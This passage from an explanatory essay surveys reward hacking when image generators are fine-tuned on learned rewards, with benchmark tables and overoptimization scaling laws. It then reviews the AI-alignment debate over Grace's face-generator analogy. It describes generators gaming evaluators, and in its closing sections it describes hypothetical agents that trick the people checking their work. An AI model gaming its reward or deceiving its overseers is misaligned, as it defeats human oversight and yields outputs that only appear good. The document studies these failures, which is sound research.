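| ReFL | yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| DRaFT | yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Reward-weighted | no | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| RAFT | no | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | no | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |

ReFL had by far the highest ImageReward rating but ranked fourth in human preference. Its images, like DRaFT's, were often overloaded with detail and high-frequency noise. The most useful comparison is between DRaFT and Zhang and colleagues' own method, because their ImageReward ratings are nearly equal and people preferred Zhang and colleagues' method, which was trained without the reward model's gradient. ReFL's low rank is harder to interpret because ReFL also pushed the rating much further. RAFT didn't use the gradient either, but it came last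 because its training diverged.

There is also a theoretical reason for caution. If the sampler adds noise and the reward gradient passes through every sampling step, methods that use the reward gradient and methods that use only the rating both estimate the gradient of the average rating. They differ in how much information they get from each image. For a 512-by-512-pixel color image, the reward gradient contains 786,432 numbers, while the rating is a single number.

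This should matter most for exploits that look like noise. In the earlier linear cat classifier example, a random change typically had only a hundredth of the effect of a coordinated one. A method that uses only ratings has to detect that tiny effect among the other differences between images. Saturation is much easier to find by trial and error, because the generator already makes some images more colorful than others and the ratings reflect this. Reward gradients should therefore speed up the discovery of noise-like exploits, while both approaches should find the evaluator's broad preferences.

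DDPO's noisy images don't contradict this. There the reward paid for noise directly, so even random variation in texture showed which way to go.

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, propose another cause of reward hacking. Reinforcement learning methods usually give every denoising step the same final reward, although early steps have little to do with it and late ones can change only details. Yan, Peng and colleagues therefore train on preferences only in the middle steps. This may well help, but ReFL and DRaFT don't give every step the same reward and still produce hacked images. *Explore or Converge?* also compares methods at the same aesthetic rating, which Zhang and colleagues didn't do. Otherwise, a method can look safe just because it optimizes less.

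### Smoother reward gradients

If faint patterns are the problem, a smoother reward should help. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, measure how sharp a reward is around an image by how far the rating drops after a small step in the worst direction:

r(x) − r(x − ρ · ∇r/‖∇r‖).

One experiment used DRaFT to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPS v2 as the reward. Sharpness correlated negatively with ratings from PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). This doesn't show that sharpness caused the ratings to fall, since both could change as training goes on.

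Their remedy provides a better test. Before computing the reward gradient, they slightly shift both the image and the generator's weights in the directions that lower the image's rating. The table shows the effect on AlignProp, another method that backpropagates the reward gradient through sampling, with HPS v2 as the training reward.

| Training | HPS v2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
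| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp with smoothing | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |

Ordinary AlignProp raised HPS v2.1 slightly and lowered PickScore, a typical sign of reward hacking. With smoothing, scores from all three evaluators rose. HPS v2.1 rose most, so smoothing also made the optimization far more effective, and reduced hacking may explain only part of the improvement. The evaluators share some biases. Kim and Sim also surveyed 17 people, but they describe the survey as too small for firm conclusions.

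Smoothing of this kind can't remove a learned reward's bias toward strong colors. Kim and Sim set ρ to 0.01. If ρ is the length of the whole change to the image, as in their formula, color values change by much less than a hundredth of a gray level on average. An oversaturated image is still oversaturated after such a small change.

### Hacking without reward gradients

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on their latent reward model with the faster version of Flow-GRPO, which uses only the ratings. They kept PickScore out of the training to check progress. At first, PickScore and the training reward both rose. Later, PickScore stalled or fell, while the training reward leveled off or fluctuated. By step 780, the generator sometimes added people who weren't in the prompt, and it drifted towards anime and illustration when the prompt didn't specify a style.

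The added people are clearly visible and may be well drawn. Liu and colleagues noticed that their reward model tended to rate images with people higher, so training on this real tendency led the generator to add people where they didn't belong. When they trained the same generator on the same reward with ReFL, they saw no obvious hacking, but they stopped after 150 steps. A gradient method stopped early can therefore look better than a gradient-free one run for a long time.

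Zhang and colleagues' method had the same kind of side effect. They measured how far the skin tones in generated images of people were from an even split among four categories, where 0 is an even split and 0.87 means everyone is in one category. Training on ImageReward raised this from 0.567 to 0.659. Individual images got better ratings, but skin tones became less varied across the set, which a rating of a single image can't measure.

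Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared several rewards, again without using their gradients. Their generator, Janus-Pro, builds an image token by token and is not a diffusion model, so the diffusion process can't be responsible for what they found. They trained it on each of these rewards for about 3,000 steps:

- HPS, a preference model, led to vivid, oversaturated images. The ratings began to collapse soon after step 1,200.
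- Grounding DINO, an object detector, led to simple scenes with the requested objects in the center.
- ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether an image fits the prompt, had a similar effect to the detector.
- HPS and the detector together gave steadier gains, but the images still looked oversaturated and unrealistic.

All four runs also produced bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and objects that merged into each other. Hong and colleagues call this a universal form of reward hacking. To see why it happened, they collected 202 pairs of images, one with such a flaw and one without, and checked which image in each pair each evaluator rated higher.

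| Evaluator | Better image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPS did about as well as chance, and the detector usually gave both images the same rating. "Exploit" is a misleading word for these two, because a generator gains little reward from a flaw like a bent racket. But it also loses none, so training can damage the structure of objects while raising the reward through color or easier detection. The aesthetic predictor is worse, because it favored the flawed image more often than not.

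### Adding an artifact detector

Since the evaluators missed these flaws, Hong and colleagues added one to detect them. Their ArtifactReward rates an image by the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. They refined the wording of the question automatically with about 200 labeled images. ArtifactReward picked the better image in 161 of the 202 pairs, though it had the advantage of being tuned on images of the same kind.

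The next table shows GPT-4o's evaluations of the results on a separate set of prompts, for the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro.

| Training reward | Realism, small | Realism, large | Aesthetics, small | Aesthetics, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
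| All three | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

Training on HPS alone made the small generator's images more realistic and the large generator's images less realistic. Perhaps the small generator's images were so poor at first that making them prettier also made them look more real, while the large generator's were already past the point where this was true.

ArtifactReward improved realism in both but made aesthetics somewhat worse. That decline may not matter if the earlier gain came from exaggerated colors. But ArtifactReward is also a learned evaluator, and a longer run could produce flaws that it misses.

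### Training on several rewards

A second reward helps when it penalizes what the first one encourages. When Liang and colleagues trained a generator only on GenEval, which rewards correct objects, counts and positions, it got these right but left out the background. Adding HPS brought back richer scenes. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training on GenEval alone raised the GenEval pass rate from 20% to 98%, while training on GenEval, HPS and CLIP together raised it to 92%. The generator still came to rely on shortcuts if training went on long enough, so they also recommend stopping early.

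Zhang and colleagues combined ImageReward with rewards for showing every requested object and for a balanced mix of skin tones. The generator trained on all of these kept most of the gain in ImageReward (0.701, compared with 0.783 when they trained on it alone), and its skin-tone imbalance fell to 0.499 instead of rising. The imbalance fell because they had thought to include a reward that measured it. Combining rewards doesn't protect a quality that none of them measures, as the bent rackets show.

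A weighted sum also lets a large false gain in one rating outweigh small losses in the others. Ba and colleagues instead start by generating a set of images for each prompt with the original generator and keeping those that no other image beats on every rating. They use these images as training targets, so the target ratings are ones the original generator has already reached. This resembles choosing the best of several candidates, which also can't stray far from what the generator normally produces.

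The paper justifies its method by arguing that earlier losses cause reward hacking because they compare every prompt's reward to the same constant C. In a loss such as C − r(x), the constant can't be the cause, because it has no gradient. A better explanation is that ordinary training keeps trying to raise a prompt's reward after the generator has reached the best image it can make without exploiting the reward model. People preferred the method's images to those of other methods in nearly 80% of comparisons, but only 17% of the images improved on all four of the ratings tracked, which an average would have hidden.

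### When to stop

Ba and colleagues also trained a generator on CLIP alone and tracked four ratings. ICT measures how well the image matches the text, and HPS and HP are preference models.

| Change in rating | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
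| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

Almost half of the CLIP gain came before the preference ratings changed. Between steps 300 and 400, CLIP rose by less than one point while HP fell by over three. But stopping at step 200 would also have lost most of the improvement in ICT, so the best stopping point depends on how much one values a closer match to the prompt. In the full method, a vision-language model monitors training for early signs of collapse, drops the reward that caused it and returns to an earlier checkpoint.

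The best-known measurements of this pattern come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller ones on its choices. They then optimized text against the smaller models and checked it with the large one. The "gold" reward from the large model first rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's rating kept improving. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold reward closely followed

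d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the early gain and β describes the damage. This β is different from the KL weight above. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β). With larger reward models and more training data, the fall began at a larger d. Choosing the best of 50 samples gives a KL divergence of ln 50 − 49/50, or about 2.9, while reinforcement learning can reach much higher values.

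The image results have the same broad shape as Gao and colleagues' results, but they don't establish that the same formulas apply. Image studies mostly plot ratings against training steps, and a step can change one generator much more than another. The checks are also weaker, because PickScore is only another approximation of what people want, whereas Gao and colleagues' gold reward was by definition the true goal of their experiment.

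Findings on KL penalties agree fairly well across the two fields. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given distance from the original model, so it worked much like early stopping. Liang and colleagues observed that hacking looks similar at similar ratings, which is consistent with this.

Later studies of language models also suggest that overoptimization can occur without reward gradients. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar rises and falls in methods such as direct preference optimization, which train on people's choices without a separate reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested groups of reward models instead of single ones. The groups reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members often made the same mistakes.

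## The dispute over generated faces and the most face-like image

The difference between a high rating and a good result also matters in a debate about whether people could safely give goals to advanced AI. In August 2022 the researcher Katja Grace published AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay on gaps in the argument that AI threatens human existence. The essay used the quality of computer-generated faces as an example, and people replying to it disputed what face generators do.

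Grace was answering a 2009 argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, because a description of what people want could be disastrous as a goal if it left out a single component. For example, a powerful system whose goal included good experiences but no equivalent of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever.

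Grace replied that this shows only what happens when someone sets a component to zero. Human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but generators trained on photographs don't leave out noses. She showed eight faces from thispersondoesnotexist.com, without picking the best ones, and all looked normal. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory leaves out the nose. Grace suspected that the plan in 2009 was closer to writing values down from memory.

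Grace argued that if networks can learn something as complicated as faces from examples, they may also learn values, and more data should shrink the remaining errors. People probably learn some of their values from examples too, so a trained system might differ from a person about as much as two people differ from each other. She added that she could not describe a slight error in values that would be catastrophic.

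### Sampling faces and maximizing a rating

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, answered on Twitter, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that an AI can learn what a face is, but the most face-like thing it can find will not look much like a human face.

A LessWrong commenter developed this into a fuller argument. A face generator turns noise into samples from a distribution of faces, whereas learned values would rate possible futures so that a system can choose among them. Such ratings are useful only if something optimizes against them. They therefore have to stay accurate on whatever the optimizer finds, which is much harder than being accurate on typical examples. Similarly, someone who wants a really good essay needs a reliable judge of essays, not just a way to produce typical ones.

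The one-dimensional Gaussian example supports Soares, because even a perfectly accurate evaluator rated an untypical value highest. So the most face-like image could be a caricature even if the face detector were flawless. The same might be true of people, and another commenter expected an image optimized for one person's face detection to look "pretty eldritch as well".

The experiments with classifiers support Soares only in part. Following a classifier's gradient produced recognizable objects when the classifier was robust, but nothing recognizable when it was ordinary. This shows that the result depends on the evaluator, but the searches were limited and none was for the most face-like image, so they don't settle what a true maximum would look like.

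### The most probable input

Some commenters objected that nobody uses a face generator to find the most face-like image. They thought the phrase naturally meant the face generated from the most probable latent input. A generator such as StyleGAN2 starts from a vector of Gaussian random numbers, and the most probable vector is all zeros. One commenter posted the image generated from that vector, and it was an ordinary face.

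This is a mild test of the generator. With 512 random numbers, nearly every draw has a length close to √512, or about 22.6. The all-zero vector has a far higher density than any of these draws. Training practically never included anything like it, but the generator still made a normal face from it.

But the test doesn't answer Soares, because the density of an input doesn't measure how face-like the resulting picture is. The density of the picture itself doesn't measure quality either. A commenter pointed out that the most probable essay under a language model may be one word repeated over and over. Dhariwal and Nichol tried to favor more probable images by lowering the sampling temperature, and got blurry results.

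A better reply is that people can get good outputs without maximizing anything. They can sample from the distribution of good essays or good portraits, which combines a model of what is typical with a judgment of what is good. Suppose 10% of a generator's images are good portraits, and an evaluator gives each of these a 50% probability of being good. The evaluator wrongly gives 100% to one misleading image in a billion, and zero to everything else. Sampling in proportion to p(x) · p(good|x) produces the misleading image about once in 50 million samples, because its rating can only double its weight relative to a good portrait. Maximizing the rating selects the misleading image every time.

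Guidance lies between these two cases. Classifier guidance raises the evaluator's probability to a power s, and the misleading image makes up about 1% of samples at s = 20 and 91% at s = 30. Increasing the guidance scale can therefore make a sampler act almost like a maximizer, even with the same generator and evaluator.

### Predictions about guidance

The commenter who had developed Soares's argument accepted that a generator's pull towards realistic images prevents nightmarish results, but objected that this regularization gives up quality for typicality. That is acceptable for faces, which are common in the training data. But a very good future might look strange by present standards, and a system that stays close to what is typical could not reach it.

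The commenter also predicted that if researchers trained a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces, using classifier guidance to get good faces from it would be "really fiddly or impossible".

None of the experiments described so far tested this directly. The closest case is Shen and colleagues' face generator, which rarely produced left-facing faces without guidance. Guidance produced them only after a change to the step size. Outputs absent from the training data would presumably be even harder to produce.

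The more general claim about quality and typicality fits the measurements fairly well, since stronger guidance usually reduced variety. But moderate guidance also improved FID, so a limited loss of variety can be worthwhile.

A defender of Grace's analogy predicted the opposite, that more optimization pressure would give better outputs according to the objective and that only "fairly contrived scenarios" would make the outcome worse. The defender also held that face generators would not develop Soares's problem under any amount of optimization pressure.

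The first part is often true, but the rest has not held up. With ordinary generators and evaluators, harder optimization produced highly rated images that were oversaturated, CLIP-guided images that people liked less than CFG's, and a picture of "a fly" that contained no fly. But harder optimization does not always make images worse. Dhariwal and Nichol's corgis became convincing only under strong guidance.

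The two commenters also disagreed about what would happen as systems grew. The defender thought developers could easily improve the generator and the evaluator together, and could often get better results by improving the generator alone. Hong and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt the second claim, because training on the same preference model made a small generator's images more realistic but a large generator's less realistic. The first claim has more support from language models, where Gao and colleagues found that optimization could go further before doing harm when the reward model was larger.

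### Planning with a diffusion model

The defender suggested that an AI could also plan in this way. A diffusion planner treats a sequence of states and actions much as an image generator treats pixels. It learns from recorded sequences and turns noise into plausible new plans. A second network estimates how good each plan's outcome would be, and the gradient of that estimate guides the sampling.

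For a robot that has to cross a room, for example, the generator might produce routes like those in its training data, while the evaluator gives shorter routes higher scores. Moderate guidance would give a shorter route than usual. Very strong guidance might give a straight line through a table, which would score well but which the robot couldn't follow. The defender reported the same pattern in diffusion planners, where stronger guidance gives plans that have higher estimated value but are less realistic.

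This weakens the claim that a change of method avoids Soares's problem, but it also shows that developers can choose how much of the problem to accept. A realistic plan that only *seems* good would be a more serious failure than a plan for the robot to walk through the table. Somebody would notice when the robot failed to do that, but it could carry out a feasible, harmful plan, and the generator's pull towards realistic plans would not prevent this.

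The critic of the analogy also objected that regularized plans can't be too different from what people have done before. The defender answered that the planner could learn from its own plans and so gradually do new things. But if that training favors highly rated plans, it becomes fine-tuning on a learned reward. In image generators, a penalty for moving away from the original distribution mostly slowed reward hacking, and the same may be true here.

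*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* rejects the comparison with faces for a related reason. It argues that a superintelligent AI would search powerfully over its model of the world, while diffusion models alone do not search. The claim about diffusion models is correct for plain sampling, but researchers have since added search to image generators by selecting among candidates and by optimizing the starting noise, so the distinction is less sharp than it was in 2022.

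### Rare errors and high stakes

Ronny Fernandez, who had asked Soares for his reaction, discussed the essay with Ege Erdil. Erdil thought its argument about faces was among its weakest and asked whether anyone would connect the face generator's representation of a face to an arbitrarily powerful optimizer. A few normal pictures show that the generator works in typical cases, but they don't show how much damage a rare mistake could do.

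Rare mistakes in generated faces do little harm, because someone sees the bad picture and the developers can correct the model. Erdil argued that such correction is a large part of why current systems work well, and that it isn't possible if the first serious mistake is a catastrophe. Fernandez said that an error in one run out of a million would be a great relief, because he had expected most superintelligent systems to aim for a worthless future. Erdil was not reassured, since many systems would make many decisions. At one error per million, a billion decisions would contain about a thousand errors.

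Erdil was not arguing for doom. He said that he was less worried about AI than Grace was, but for other reasons.

Zack Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) describes an experiment that shows how a network can be almost perfect on typical inputs and still be unsafe to optimize against. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. It made no errors on 10 million random points, but its decision boundary was an ellipsoid that crossed both spheres in places, so it mislabeled some points on each. An optimizer can search for those points even though random sampling almost never hits them.

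Davis grants Grace's point about noses, that learning from data makes a system less likely to leave out something important. But a function that is right almost all the time on natural inputs "isn't safe" to use for an enormous search over unnatural ones. How much this matters depends on how robust networks can become. In 2018 Yudkowsky expected learned functions to keep "weird squiggles" that more computing power would not remove. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data.

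Davis considers later evidence somewhat favorable to Christiano. Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo trained robust image classifiers and then searched for changes to images that altered the classifiers' answers. They limited the changes to a length of 30, whereas two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. The changes also altered what people reported seeing when they looked at the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same length did not. The classifiers and the people were apparently responding to many of the same features.

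The result also means that small, well-chosen changes can fool people, at least at a glance. One person who replied to Davis raised this as a problem for using human judgment as the standard. They also noted that adversarial training needs a list of allowed attacks, which nobody can write for a superintelligent system that might do anything. In the image experiments, for example, training a classifier against small pixel changes gave it almost no protection against slight warping.

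### Turner's argument against searching for the highest rating

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, accepted much of this but drew a different conclusion. He argued that if a search for the highest-rated plan will find the evaluator's mistakes, developers should not build agents whose purpose is to carry out that search. Such an agent would count a plan that fools the evaluator as the best plan available. The evaluator would then have to improve every time the agent became more capable, because one part of the system, the agent, would constantly be working against another, the evaluator.

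Turner thought that people show an alternative, since they don't most want to befriend whatever would most strongly trigger their sense that someone is a potential friend. He wrote that no known agent "makes decisions by extremizing its own concept activations". Someone who wants to help a friend will usually think of a few plans and estimate how well each would work. If they notice that a plan looks good only because of a mistake in the estimate, they have a reason to drop it, because their aim is to help the friend rather than to get a high estimate.

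This is a strong argument against treating maximization as the only way to use learned values, and ordinary image sampling shows that a system can be useful without it. But choosing the plan with the highest estimate still favors overestimates. If 50 plans are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 2.2 too high on average. That error is far smaller than in an unrestricted search, which can reach the largest errors that exist.

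A harder problem is that developers may not know how to train an agent with the motivation Turner describes, or how to tell it apart from one that wants high ratings. Developers also face pressure to optimize. One commenter argued that imitating a distribution doesn't help a system exceed human performance, and that methods that can help, such as reinforcement learning, soon show the familiar failures. The defender of Grace's analogy had replied that people usually don't push image models towards the maximum "unless they intentionally want something horrifying". Since then, researchers have often fine-tuned image generators on learned rewards to get better images, and in some cases the result was reward hacking.

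### Where the comparison with images breaks down

Fernandez and Erdil agreed that people can judge a picture of a face almost perfectly but can't judge most plans as well, and that this difference is important. For example, if someone replaced a diamond with a copy, a camera might still show what looks like the original in its room. Fernandez therefore saw the main difficulty as getting a system to reveal what it knows, rather than the complexity of human values.

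The evidence from images seems reassuring partly because researchers found many cases of reward hacking by looking at the pictures, and could stop training before anything worse happened. With a complicated plan, the system might learn to exploit the judgment of the people checking it. Even images can pass inspection if they contain changes people can't see or appeal to biases people share.

In another respect, the image experiments may make the problem look worse than it is. CLIP and the preference models are fairly simple evaluators that rate one finished image at a time. A capable agent might understand people much better than these models do, and could ask them about doubtful cases before acting. The defender of the analogy argued that it is inconsistent to imagine a superintelligence whose model of the world is too poor to evaluate its own plans.

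Several participants replied that understanding was never the main issue. A superintelligent AI would know what people value but might not care. The defender answered that developers have to give a system its values before it becomes superhuman, so it matters how well networks can learn values early on. Face generators can't resolve this disagreement. They show that networks can learn a complicated concept, but they have no goals of their own that could conflict with it.

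An image generator also doesn't plan. It may produce a picture that exploits a flaw in CLIP, but it can't anticipate who will inspect the picture or arrange for them to see a different one. An agent that acts in the world might be able to do both. The critic of the analogy therefore thought that, for a really difficult task, tricking the people who check the work would have to be at least as hard as doing the task.
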